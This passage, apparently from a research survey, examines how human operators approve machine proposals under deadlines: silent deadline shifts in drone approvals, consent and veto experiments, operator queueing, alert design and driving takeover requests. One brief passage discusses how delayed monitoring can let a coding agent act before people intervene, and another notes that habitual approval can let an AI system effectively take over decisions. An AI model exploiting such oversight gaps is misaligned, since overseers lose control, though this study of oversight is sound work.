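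The drone can also receive the new forecast and keep the old deadline. This could happen if the planner checks only whether the route is still safe. At 14:00:30 the route is safe, because a drone that left then would land at 14:04:20, before the gusts arrive at 14:06. The route keeps passing this check until 14:02:10, the last moment at which the drone could leave and still land in time. The operator's approval needs ten seconds to reach the drone, so her deadline is 14:02:00, when the route still passes. The check is correct each time, but it doesn't show her that her deadline is now three minutes earlier.

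If the planner does calculate the new deadline, it still needs a way to report the change. When a request is a single message reading "approve by 14:05", the designer has to add a second kind of message for corrections and a rule for sending it. Even then, the poor radio link may lose the correction. An operator who sees 14:05 on the screen cannot tell whether the deadline is unchanged or an update has failed to arrive.

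Now suppose the update reaches the control station at 14:00:50, and the label changes from "14:05" to "14:02". The operator read the label ten seconds ago and is now studying the map. One digit has changed in a part of the screen she has no reason to look at again. A log would record that the station displayed the correct deadline for more than a minute before it passed, so an investigator might blame her for missing it.

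Finally, she may notice the change and misunderstand it. With six requests open, she could connect the new time with the wrong drone, or mistake 14:02 for the planned departure time. Her procedures may also require her to ask about power lines before every approval, without covering what to do if there is no time to ask. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis of a robot used in breast imaging, lists the causes commonly considered in STPA for human operators, including missing, delayed or unclear information from the system, misunderstandings of how the system behaves, and errors or gaps in procedures.

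Leveson and Thomas describe how missing information changed the way skilled people behaved. Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left this out, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals or more training would not have fixed the cause. Similarly, an operator who often approves too late may be responding sensibly to what her screen shows.

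Each of these scenarios implies a safety requirement.

| Where the news is lost | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| The drone does not detect the change | The system must check the conditions behind each open request often enough to detect a change while the operator can still act on it |
| The planner does not recalculate | The planner must recalculate the deadline of every open request whenever one of the inputs to it changes |
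| The new deadline does not reach the control station | The system must send every change of deadline to the operator and warn her if it can no longer confirm the deadline on her screen |
| The display changes without attracting attention | The system must alert the operator when a deadline moves earlier |
| The operator keeps an outdated picture | The alert must identify the request and give the new deadline, and procedures must say what to do when the usual checks would take too long |

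Johnson and colleagues recommend alerting the operator, and the other four requirements apply the same reasoning to the flood drone. Meeting only four of the five would not be enough, because the operator would still act on the old deadline. A team that tested only the planner and another that tested only the display could both report success.

These requirements can create new hazards, so Johnson and colleagues say designers should repeat the analysis after every change. In another of their scenarios, the software revises its plan so often that the operator cannot assess one version before the next replaces it. The flood operator took 50 seconds to understand the route, so if the drone sent a new one every 30 seconds, she would never finish reviewing any of them. A new deadline for the same route is less disruptive because she can continue her review, but frequent alerts would still interrupt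 her. Johnson and colleagues require that constant updates never leave the operator unable to respond.

Johnson and colleagues also consider what happens after approval, and ask which controller should be responsible for making sure that an approved command is still appropriate. A plan can stop fitting the mission before the drone carries it out if the operator approved it far in advance or if interference delayed the command. The system may be unable to detect that an approved plan is no longer valid, or the operator may have no way to change it. These are causes of the staleness described earlier, and an alert about the deadline would not prevent them.

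The same question applies while a request is still waiting. The planner's designers may expect the operator to watch the weather, while she expects the planner to do so. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to find such problems in teams of people and machines. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, looks at combinations of commands from several controllers and searches for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in their authority. Kopeikin applied it to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. A single analysis that finds no silent deadline shifts is therefore not enough to conclude that a system has none.

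### Timing failures in other published analyses

A late command can also come from the people who plan a mission. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) uses a security version of STPA to study a hypothetical mission by a small reconnaissance drone. The researchers first held a structured discussion with two commanders and two system designers about what the mission had to achieve and which outcomes would be unacceptable. The most serious of these outcomes was the loss of people or equipment because of wrong or missing information.

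Two of the timing failures in the hazard table resemble an expired plan. A planner designates a surveillance area that is no longer useful, or specifies a target that is no longer of interest. The drone could then fly perfectly and send back clear but useless video while a threat elsewhere goes unseen.

Carter and colleagues identify the timing failure in their table, but the safety constraints they derived from it, one for each command, do not prevent it. The planner must choose an area that covers every current or future operation that needs reconnaissance, and must indicate a specific target. Neither constraint requires anyone to check the order again or withdraw it when the situation changes, so a planner could satisfy both at noon and still have the drone filming an empty field at three o'clock.

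In other cases, the person runs out of time while trying to understand a proposal. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses a different method, which examines each point where a person and a machine exchange information. In its fictional example, an AI system advises an air traffic controller on where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. The example is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an aircraft with a fuel emergency an earlier landing.

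The researchers list three ways the advice could fail the controller. The recommended sequence could change frequently, be incomprehensible, or take too long to understand. They suggest that after several bad experiences with incomprehensible advice, the controller may stop reading the advice or accept it without understanding it.

The researchers also trace the problem to possible causes inside the AI system, one of which is that a small change in the input reorders the whole sequence. Designers can generally reduce this kind of instability by making software ignore small fluctuations, but for approval requests, such a filter could also hide a real deadline shift. If the predicted gusts moved forward by ten seconds at a time, a filter that compared each forecast only with the previous one might never report a change, even after the deadline had moved by three minutes.

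Larwood and colleagues provide a set of questions about the machine's output, such as its accuracy, bias and stability. They suggest that others could add a set about time-dependency. An analyst can use the published questions to identify advice that changes too often, but none directly covers good advice that expires while the controller is reading it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that commands given at the wrong time, or for the wrong length of time, could be particularly difficult to handle because AI systems and the people controlling them may act at different speeds. Using a model of a generic AI company, Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with a coding agent. They conclude that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid command ineffective. A person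 might correctly reject a change to the company's software after the agent has already built on it. They based the model on public documents, so it does not show how long any particular company takes to respond.

The time for a decision may be shortest when the most is happening. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that tracks the status of military units and continuously proposes new tasks for them. The number of proposals an officer must review depends on how quickly the system produces them, regardless of how many staff are available. During intense operations, unit status changes more often and the system proposes more tasks, so the officer has the least time to intervene.

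A backlog of proposals could hide a deadline shift. Suppose an officer needs one minute to review each proposal. If the system sends one every two minutes, she can keep up. If it sends two every minute, then after ten minutes she has reviewed ten and another ten are waiting. If she reviews them in order, she will not open the newest for another nine minutes. If its deadline moves earlier during that time, an update inside the proposal will not alert her, because she has not opened it.

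Sorting the proposals by type might not solve the problem. In another example of the same system, Richard and colleagues describe two proposed reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force one hour before that force goes into action. They show that testers could put both in the same category and examine only one. A list that ranked proposals by category would also give them equal priority, although a late decision about the protecting unit could lead to many more deaths.

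Richard and colleagues expect officers to approve more proposals as the system becomes more reliable and as approval becomes a habit, so a high approval rate does not show whether officers are still checking. The researchers argue that if officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. This is a reasoned illustration, and the researchers did not observe real officers. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and held about a dozen interviews but did no experiments, and they acknowledge that they mostly inferred how such systems would strain existing test methods.

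They recommend measuring how often officers reject proposals and recording the reasons. This would help reveal approval by habit, but it would miss a silent deadline shift, because an officer who approves an expired plan has not rejected anything. To find those cases afterwards, the records would also need both the deadline on the officer's screen and the real deadline at the moment of approval.

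## Experiments on approving machine proposals under time pressure

Because a high approval rate does not show whether people are still checking the proposals, experimenters can plant faults in the proposals and count how many people notice.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to *clearances*, the instructions that air traffic controllers give to aircraft. The 757 has a computer that can follow a programmed route and descent. The automation relied on the pilots' consent, and each descent contained a different conflict that should have led them to refuse or step in.

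### The conflicts that pilots missed

Some conflicts were in the clearance itself, and others were in how the automation carried it out. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the types below. The examples apply them to the flood drone.

| Type of conflict | What is wrong | Example with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction breaks another limit or rule | The route enters airspace reserved for helicopters |
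| Impossible goal | The instruction does not fit the current situation | The drone has to "descend" to a height above its present one |
| Automation does less than expected | It leaves out part of the task | The drone takes the new route but keeps the old landing spot |
| Automation does more than expected | It adds something | Accepting a new landing spot also deletes the no-fly zone around a power line |
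| Automation does the task in an unexpected way | The method is undesirable | The drone reaches the right roof by flying low over a crowd |

The experimenters also varied the time pressure and whether the messages appeared as text or graphics, and they studied the effect of software that automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's systems.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the automation carried out a clearance incorrectly, and they were most likely to miss the fault when the automation did more than they expected.

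According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000), the 757's computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot changes the landing runway. It does so because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to meet those limits. Pilots mostly check that the automation has done what they expected, so they often don't look for a deletion.

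Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page they needed to detect one error still missed it. Olson blames the page's cluttered layout of similar-looking numbers. A reviewer reading a log of the pages each pilot opened might have concluded that these pilots had checked for the error.

Automatic loading saved the pilots some typing, but it left them less aware of what the aircraft was doing. Those who used it were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, they responded late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Typing the altitude by hand may have served as a check, because it gave pilots a reason to compare it with their current altitude.

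Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control also contributed to missed conflicts, as one might expect when the controller's instruction is wrong. Low trust in the automation contributed too, which is more surprising, since a suspicious pilot might be expected to check more. So telling operators to trust a system less will not necessarily help them find its mistakes. Detection also did not improve steadily with experience, since pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's errors. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and did not yet have enough experience to replace it.

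These results matter for late approvals because answering faster, the obvious remedy for a missed deadline, can lead a pilot to consent to a faulty clearance. More time would not have fully solved the problem, because time pressure was only one of several causes. A pilot who does not know that the computer deletes altitude limits could study the new runway for another minute without thinking to check whether the limits were still there.

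The experiment probably does not show how often pilots miss such conflicts in ordinary flying. Every descent contained one, so participants may have become suspicious after the first few. Faults are rarer in normal work, and people may miss more of them. The 757's computer follows fixed rules, so a pilot can learn that changing the runway deletes the limits. An AI agent may plan the same task differently each time, so its operator has less chance to learn what to expect. Unexpected additions would probably be harder to catch as a result, but the experiment did not test this.

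### How much checking a deadline allows

According to Olson's summary of a review by Edland and Svenson, people under time pressure use less information or use it more superficially. They give more weight to the sources they consider most important and tend to stay with one strategy. A drone operator, for example, might look at the map and ignore a line of text about the no-fly zone.

Some hurry may still be worthwhile. In an invented example, a careful check of a route takes three and a half minutes and finds 90% of faults, while a quick look takes 90 seconds and finds 40%. Approving a sound route on time scores 10 points, approving a faulty one scores −30, and rejecting a route or letting it expire scores 0. Of 100 requests, 50 have a two-minute deadline and 50 have a five-minute deadline, and each group includes 10 faulty routes.

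| How the operator works | Answers on time | Faulty routes approved on time | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every route carefully | 50 | 1 | 370 |
| Takes a quick look at every route | 100 | 12 | 440 |
| Checks carefully when she has five minutes, looks quickly when she has two | 100 | 7 | 590 |

The third approach is by far the best, but the operator can use it only if she knows which requests are urgent. If a silent deadline shift has left every request showing five minutes, including the urgent ones, she will check them all carefully and get the result in the first row, which is the worst in the table.

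The table also shows why measuring how many answers arrive on time isn't enough. The second and third approaches both score 100%, but one lets through almost twice as many faulty routes. Experimenters can count these because they planted the faults. In normal use, a faulty approval may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, or even afterwards.

When only two minutes remain, the operator has to choose between a quick look and no approval at all. If a fraction f of routes is faulty, the average value of a quick look is

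10 × (1 − f) − 0.6 × 30 × f = 10 − 28f

With one faulty route in five, this comes to 4.4, so a quick look is better than letting the plan expire. A quick look stops being worthwhile when more than about 36% of routes are faulty. If it found only 10% of faults, that limit would be about 27%. Detection could well be that low for unexpected additions, which pilots found hardest to notice.

### Where the waiting time goes

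Each pilot had one aircraft to think about. An operator who supervises several drones can lose time before she begins to check anything. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide the time that a vehicle spends waiting for a person into three parts:

- *Interaction* is the time the operator spends understanding the problem, deciding what to do and sending an instruction.
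- *Queueing* is the time the vehicle waits while she deals with another one.
- *Loss of situation awareness* is the time before she realizes that the vehicle needs her.

For a drone that has sent a request, the three parts together roughly make up the response time.

Cummings and Mitchell used this division to correct an earlier formula for *fan-out*, the number of vehicles that one person can control. The formula compares neglect time (NT), during which a vehicle performs acceptably without help, with interaction time (IT):

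fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can fly for 10 minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes 2 minutes, the operator can attend to five other drones while the first one flies. The fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. This assumes that she notices every request immediately and that no two arrive together. To allow for such delays, Cummings and Mitchell add a waiting time, WT, made up of all the queueing and all the time lost before the operator notices:

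fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each request also waits 3 minutes, the fan-out falls to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

They then measured the delays in a simulator. Twelve people each supervised four armed drones, which had to strike air defense sites within set time windows. Nine were military officers or trainees, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones professionally. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

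The software recorded the delays from mouse clicks and time stamps. Each share in this table is one average divided by the sum of all three.

| Part of the delay | When the software counted it | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting the drone to sending a solution | 81.5 s | 21% |
| Queueing | While the operator finished with one drone before turning directly to the next | 35.0 s | 9% |
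| Loss of situation awareness | While a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 s | 69% |

Cummings and Mitchell attributed 63% of the delay to lost awareness in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These percentages are more useful than the delays in seconds, because the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission and the averages may cover a whole session instead of a single request. If the percentages are right, most of the delay came before the operator started working on the problem. Deciding twice as fast would have directly removed only about a tenth of the delay, plus a little of the queueing time.

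But the software judged awareness from mouse clicks, so it would have counted participants as unaware while they were thinking about a problem they had already noticed. Part of the 69% may therefore belong to interaction. Participants also had to work out for themselves when some drones needed help, for example when one was still circling because they had forgotten to arm and fire its weapon. A system that sends explicit approval requests should lose less time this way, if people notice the requests.

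Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit on the number of drones a person can handle, not as an exact count. Even that limit may be too high, because the waiting time is likely to increase with each added drone.

### How queues grow

Each participant supervised four drones, so the experiment did not measure the effect of supervising more. A standard queueing model gives some idea of that effect. Suppose again that each drone flies for 10 minutes on average between requests and that each decision takes 2 minutes on average. Both times are exponentially distributed. The operator notices every request immediately and answers requests in the order they arrive, and a drone that is waiting sends no further requests.

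| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.0 min |
| 2 | 32% | 2.3 min |
| 4 | 60% | 3.3 min |
| 6 | 81% | 4.8 min |
| 8 | 93% | 7.2 min |
| 10 | 98% | 10.4 min |

Going from one drone to two adds only 20 seconds to the average response time, but going from eight to ten adds more than three minutes. An operator with few drones is usually free when a request arrives. As she gets busier, each new request is more likely to have to wait behind others.

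The original formula gave a fan-out of six for these numbers. If the six drones' requests were evenly spaced, none would have to wait, because six 2-minute decisions fit exactly into a 12-minute cycle. With random timing, the average response takes 4.8 minutes, so the operator would often miss a five-minute deadline. Other studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found significantly worse performance when operators were busy more than 70% of the time, as they would be with five drones in this example.

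The model also assumes that each drone needs help independently of the others. If one storm causes all six to send a request at the same moment, the last will wait about 12 minutes for an answer. The operator could shorten the delay by rushing through the queue, but she would then approve routes after only a quick look.

### When a timeline becomes a distraction

To test whether showing people their upcoming deadlines helps them plan, Cummings and Mitchell gave each participant one of four displays. The first listed target times and expected arrivals in a table. The second showed the same information as a colored timeline covering the next 15 minutes. The third used the timeline but also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at the same time, and recommended schedule changes. The fourth used the plain timeline with management by exception, in which the computer armed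 and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

The plain timeline did not clearly reduce interaction time compared with the basic table. Interaction took less time with recommendations and with management by exception. But in the harder session, drones waited in queues longer with recommendations than with management by exception, and about as long as with the table.

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) explains that these participants became fixated on perfecting the schedule. They could ask to move a target time, as Friday could postpone a meeting. The chance of approval was almost 100% if they asked 15 minutes ahead and zero if the deadline was immediate. Participants with recommendations spent their free moments trying to remove future busy periods while drones that already needed help waited. The computer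 considered only one conflict at a time, so accepting its advice could create another conflict later.

Operators also tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty visually. They could then give attention to a request with little chance of success instead of a drone that needed it.

The trouble arose with a timeline that kept pointing out things to improve, so the result doesn't show that timelines in general are distracting. Only three people used each version of the display, and Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small numbers limit how far the results apply. For a queue of requests from AI agents, the experiment suggests testing whether forecasts of future work draw people away from the request that expires next. Other experiments have examined the form of the alert itself.

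### Does acting unless somebody objects work better?

Management by exception shortens the wait for an answer, but participants who used it still lost time. Their predicted fan-out was 36% lower than under the original formula, the smallest reduction of the four groups. The computer took over only arming and firing, so operators still had to notice when a route needed changing, which caused a delay that no veto period could remove.

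These participants also showed signs of *automation bias*, a tendency to follow a machine's suggestions without enough independent checking. Everyone in the group had 30 seconds to object, so the experiment can't show whether a longer period would have helped.

Other direct comparisons are inconclusive. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) and a later experiment by Ruff's group examined people supervising up to four simulated aircraft. According to Cummings and Mitchell, consent had significant advantages over manual control, but the findings for exception were mixed. Consent gave the best performance and situational awareness in the first experiment but made no difference in the second.

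Cummings and Mitchell criticize these comparisons for assigning one level of automation to everything the aircraft did. Steering, choosing a route and managing the mission are separate tasks, and a person might safely leave steering to a machine but want to approve mission decisions. A result in favor of consent for the whole aircraft therefore does not show which decisions benefited from it. In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of steering and route choice constant and varied only the automation of mission management.

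The airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* tended to prefer management by exception, in which automation acts unless the pilot objects, when time was short. This is consistent with the evidence of automation bias, because pilots may reasonably want fewer requests when they are busy, even if they then catch fewer mistakes. In the survey, 78.2% of respondents said that automation had surprised them at some point.

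Olson and Sarter showed that consent often fails under time pressure, but they do not settle the matter either, because they had no group working by exception. Pilots who missed a conflict when prompted for consent might have missed it just as often when they had to object unprompted. A fair test would give both groups the same deadlines and planted faults, and count both late and wrong decisions. It would also need several veto periods, because 10 seconds and five minutes could produce opposite results.

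Studies of reliance on automation can also appear to disagree because they measure different things. In an air traffic control experiment, time pressure was unrelated to how much people relied on an automated aid. Participants in that experiment decided whether to use the aid, while Olson and Sarter's pilots had to notice errors in automation already part of the aircraft.

Overall reliance can stay the same while checking gets worse. Suppose an operator receives ten routes, one of them faulty. With plenty of time, she approves the nine sound routes and rejects the faulty one. In a hurry, she approves the faulty route and rejects a sound one. She accepts 90% of the proposals both times, but her detection rate falls from 100% to zero.

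### The cost of saying no

A person who finds a fault in a proposal still needs a better alternative. In another experiment that Olson describes, pilots used a complex planning aid to choose a route. They often followed its risky suggestions when it failed to account for where dangerous weather was heading. Olson argues that pilots can lose their authority in practice if such a system's reasoning is too complex to assess. The drone's operator would face the same difficulty if the software gave her a detailed route based on an old wind forecast.

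People did better in two field trials of a disaster game, which Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues describe in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*. Players walked around outdoors with smartphones and had to rescue people, animals and materials before an imaginary radioactive cloud reached them. Each rescue required two players with the right combination of roles, such as a soldier and a transporter to move fuel. Planning software chose the teams and their tasks. Coordinators at headquarters could see the whole cloud, while players outside had only a radiation reading for their own position.

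In the first trial, the software sent its plan directly to the players, while the coordinators monitored it and intervened when they saw a need. In the second, the coordinators could inspect and edit each plan before approving it. They worked successfully with the software in most cases and corrected some of its proposals. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this closer involvement may be preferable when unexpected problems arise.

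The researchers changed the software between the two trials and concentrated on the players outdoors in the first and on headquarters in the second, so the trials were not a controlled comparison. They analyzed videos and game records to understand how people worked together. The results therefore show that approval can work in a fast-moving game, but not how many rescues it gained or lost, or how professional rescuers would perform.

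Rejecting one player's task could disrupt everybody else's, and calculating a new plan from scratch could take a long time. The software therefore worked out alternatives in advance for every possible combination of rejections, so it could quickly choose another plan when somebody refused a task. This feature may matter wherever people approve plans under time pressure.

Unless an alternative is ready, an operator may have a good reason to approve a plan she knows is flawed. In another survey that Olson cites, more than 75% of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control. The drone's operator could face a similar problem if she sees a power line on the route with two minutes left and a replacement takes three minutes to calculate. Rejecting the proposal would then mean that the drone does not go, but she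 would still have time to check a second route if one were ready.

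## Experiments on alerts and takeover requests

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, most of the delay came before the operator started working on a problem. If the same is true of approval requests, improving the alert could save more time than speeding up the decision.

The flood drone's operator needs one alert to make her notice a new request, and another to correct her belief about how much time is left if the deadline moves from 14:05 to 14:02 while she is reviewing the route. An alert that works well for a new request could fail for a deadline shift.

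### How an alert conveys urgency

A countdown is the most exact urgency signal because it shows how much time is left. The label "approve by 14:05" gives the same information, but the operator has to check a clock and subtract. Sounds, colors and vibrations are less exact. A fast beep can suggest that she should answer soon, but not whether she has 20 seconds or two minutes. However, she can hear it while looking at something else.

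*Urgency mapping* means making an alert seem as urgent as the situation is. Much of the early work concerned sound. In *Improving auditory warning design*, Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991) found that speed, rhythm, pitch range and melody had clear and consistent effects on how urgent a warning seemed. They used these findings to create 13 warnings and predict how listeners would rank them. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was highly significant.

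Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in a follow-up with the same main title, measured how much each property of a sound contributes. They examined speed, pitch, the number of repetitions and *inharmonicity*, which is how far a sound's overtones depart from those of a musical note. For each property they fitted a power law:

perceived urgency = k × (amount of the property)^m

The larger the exponent m, the more a change in the property affects perceived urgency. If m were 1 for speed and 0.5 for pitch (invented values), doubling the rate of the beeps would double the perceived urgency, but the pitch would have to be four times as high to do the same. Hellier and her colleagues calculated equal steps of urgency for three of the properties and combined them in a new set of sounds. Listeners ranked these sounds much as predicted.

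These experiments show that designers can control how urgent a warning seems, but the listeners only judged the sounds, so the results don't show that people answer an urgent-sounding warning sooner. An operator could correctly judge a beep to be urgent and still finish her conversation with the boat crew before answering it.

Haas and Edworthy report in *Modeling the perceived urgency of multitone signals* (1995) that in some workplaces, how urgent a warning sounds is seriously mismatched with how urgent the event is. To study the causes, they built 27 signals from three pitches, three gap lengths and three loudness levels, which ranged from 5 to 40 decibels above the background noise. With such a mismatch, a shrill alarm for a low battery could distract an operator from a request that is about to expire, and a soft chime for that request could lead her to leave it until later. *The perceived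 urgency and detection time of multi-tone and frequency-modulated warning signals* (1993) adds that people often cannot detect warnings where they work, a problem that changing the rhythm will not fix.

Touch can also convey degrees of urgency. In *EEG correlates to perceived urgency elicited by vibration stimulation* (2024), participants rated the urgency of vibration patterns felt on the upper body. They rated the pattern meant to be very urgent above the one meant to be urgent, and both above no vibration. They noticed the two patterns 99% and 97% of the time. As with the sounds, these ratings don't measure how fast people respond.

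The effect of a warning's loudness depends on its wording. Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues (2024), in *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase of reaction times*, describe an earlier driving-simulator experiment that combined the words "notice" and "danger" with two sound levels, 70 and 85 decibels. Warnings worked best with "notice" at 85 decibels or "danger" at 70. A loud "danger" led to performance about as poor as a quiet "notice". Making every feature of an urgent alert as strong as possible may therefore lead to a worse response.

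### When a stronger alert slows the answer

Einhäuser and colleagues tested whether a more noticeable alert leads to a faster answer. Twenty people watched a small square in the middle of a screen and pressed a button to show whether its gap was on the left or the right. In one trial out of eight, a second square appeared to one side, with a frame around it and a tone from the same direction. Participants had to report whether the gap in this square was at the top or the bottom before they could continue with the first task. An eye tracker recorded when they looked at the second square.

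Each person received about 640 of these alerts. The experimenters varied the loudness of the tone and the contrast of the frame in eight steps each, and people looked at the new square sooner when the tone was louder or the frame had more contrast. The two had about the same effect on where people looked, but only the louder tone clearly produced faster answers. When the frame had more contrast, people took longer to respond after looking, which cancelled some or all of the time they gained by looking sooner.

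Loudness had a modest benefit, accounting for about 1.6% of all the variation in response time, or about 20% after removing the differences between participants. For contrast, the figures were 0.4% and 5.6%, and the experimenters could not distinguish its effect from chance.

The frame helped people find the square but then competed with it for their attention. A second experiment, with 19 people, supports this explanation. It varied how long the frame stayed on screen, from 25 to 800 milliseconds. On average, people answered fastest when the frame disappeared after 200 milliseconds, and their answers slowed as the duration rose to 600. In a third experiment, the duration of the tone made no measurable difference, perhaps because a sound does not interfere with looking.

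These effects lasted fractions of a second, which matters little to an operator who needs three minutes to check a route. The result is more useful as a warning about what to measure. The strongest frame would have seemed best if the experiment had used only an eye tracker. Similarly, a distracting alert could look successful if the only measure is when operators open their requests.

### What an interruption costs

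An alert can also harm the work it interrupts, but participants in the first of these experiments returned to the old task easily. They answered it correctly 97.5% of the time just after an alert, compared with 95.8% in other trials. They did have trouble stopping the old task, although they knew that alerts would keep coming, and began 4.7% of alert trials by pressing a button that belonged to it.

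The old task was unusually easy to resume. Each square was a separate problem, so participants had no half-finished reasoning to remember. An operator who has followed two-thirds of a route and is waiting for an answer about power lines has much more to remember.

Interrupting a complicated task can delay critical steps in a real emergency. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an American Airlines flight whose engine caught fire soon after takeoff in 2007. The pilots interrupted their checklist several times for reasonable tasks that could have waited, such as telling the flight attendants that they were going back. US accident investigators found that the resulting delay in critical steps, including shutting off fuel to the burning engine, contributed to further failures.

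Whether an alert should interrupt the operator immediately depends on the deadlines of both her current task and the new one. Suppose she needs another minute to finish checking route A, which she must approve within three minutes. A request for route B arrives, which will also take a minute to check. If she leaves route A, she will need 30 seconds to find her place again.

| Time available for route B | If she finishes A first | If she switches to B immediately |
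|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | A is on time, B is 30 seconds late | Both are on time |
| 5 minutes | Both are on time | Both are on time, but she loses 30 seconds |

An immediate alert helps in the first case and wastes time in the second. Software that has both deadlines can distinguish the cases. If its deadline for route B is outdated, it may send the alert too late.

### Takeover requests in automated cars

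Drivers of some automated cars also have to switch tasks at short notice. The car drives itself while the driver watches a video, until it signals the driver to take control. This differs from approval because the driver has to take over the task, not just agree to a plan. But in a driving simulator, researchers can set the exact deadline and see how people use the time.

In this research, the *time budget* is the time a driver has to resume control before the car reaches a hazard or the limit of what it can handle. An experimenter can vary it by changing how far away an obstacle is when the takeover request appears. At 100 km/h, an obstacle 139 meters ahead gives the driver five seconds, and one 278 meters ahead gives ten. The *takeover time* is how long the driver takes to resume control after the request.

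Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Average takeover times were shorter when:

- the situation was more urgent
- the driver was not using a handheld device or doing another task that required looking away from the road
- the driver had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment
- the request used sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone or no request

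Age had no consistent effect in these experiments. Sound and vibration have an advantage over a light on the dashboard because a driver who is watching a video may not see the light.

The effect of urgency is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest distinguishing drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. A driver who takes six seconds when ten are available may be unable to respond faster, or may be using the extra time to look around. Comparing average takeover times cannot separate these explanations.

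Takeover time also does not measure how well a driver took over. Suppose one driver swerves after one second without checking the next lane, while another checks the mirrors and changes lanes smoothly after four seconds. The first driver has the shorter takeover time but might hit another car.

Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, write that the meta-analysis linked longer time budgets to longer takeover times and better performance. But Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, say that their meta-analysis examined takeover time, not takeover quality. It therefore supports the claim that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, but is weaker evidence that they take over better.

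Average takeover times also don't show which drivers are most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang point out that individual drivers may take much longer than the average, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The meta-analysis found that takeover times tended to vary more in studies with longer averages, so a small increase in the average can make very late responses much more common.

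Suppose that drivers have seven seconds to take over, and that the standard deviation of their takeover times is half the average. If the times have a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2% of drivers will be too late when the average is three seconds, and about 8% when it is four. Increasing the average by a third almost quadruples the number of late drivers. An experiment on approval requests should therefore report how many people missed the deadline as well as their average response time.

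Early notice of a takeover might help drivers respond faster and better, because they could put down a phone and look at the road before having to act. The findings about handheld devices and visual tasks make this plausible. The benefit of earlier practice with takeovers does not establish that notice helps, because practice is different from advance warning. Notice can also distract people from current work, as it did when the drone operators kept rearranging future events while other drones waited.

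### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for automated lane keeping, in which a car stays in its lane and controls its speed without further input from the driver. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation specifies how a takeover request, which it calls a *transition demand*, must become more noticeable. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a *minimum-risk maneuver*, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

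| Time since the request began | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car gives a visual signal together with sound, vibration or both. It also suspends videos and other unrelated activities on its built-in displays, and continues driving |
| No later than 4 seconds | The car escalates the request. Unless it is standing still, it must include a warning that the driver can feel |
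| No earlier than 10 seconds | If the driver has not taken control, the car starts the minimum-risk maneuver |
| When the maneuver starts | The signal changes to emphasize urgency, for example by flashing red |

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting the maneuver, but this does not guarantee that every driver can take over safely in that time. After a severe failure, the car may start the maneuver immediately. The driver can still take control while the car is slowing down, so a late answer remains useful. With the flood drone, a late answer is no longer useful once the drone is over the water in strong gusts.

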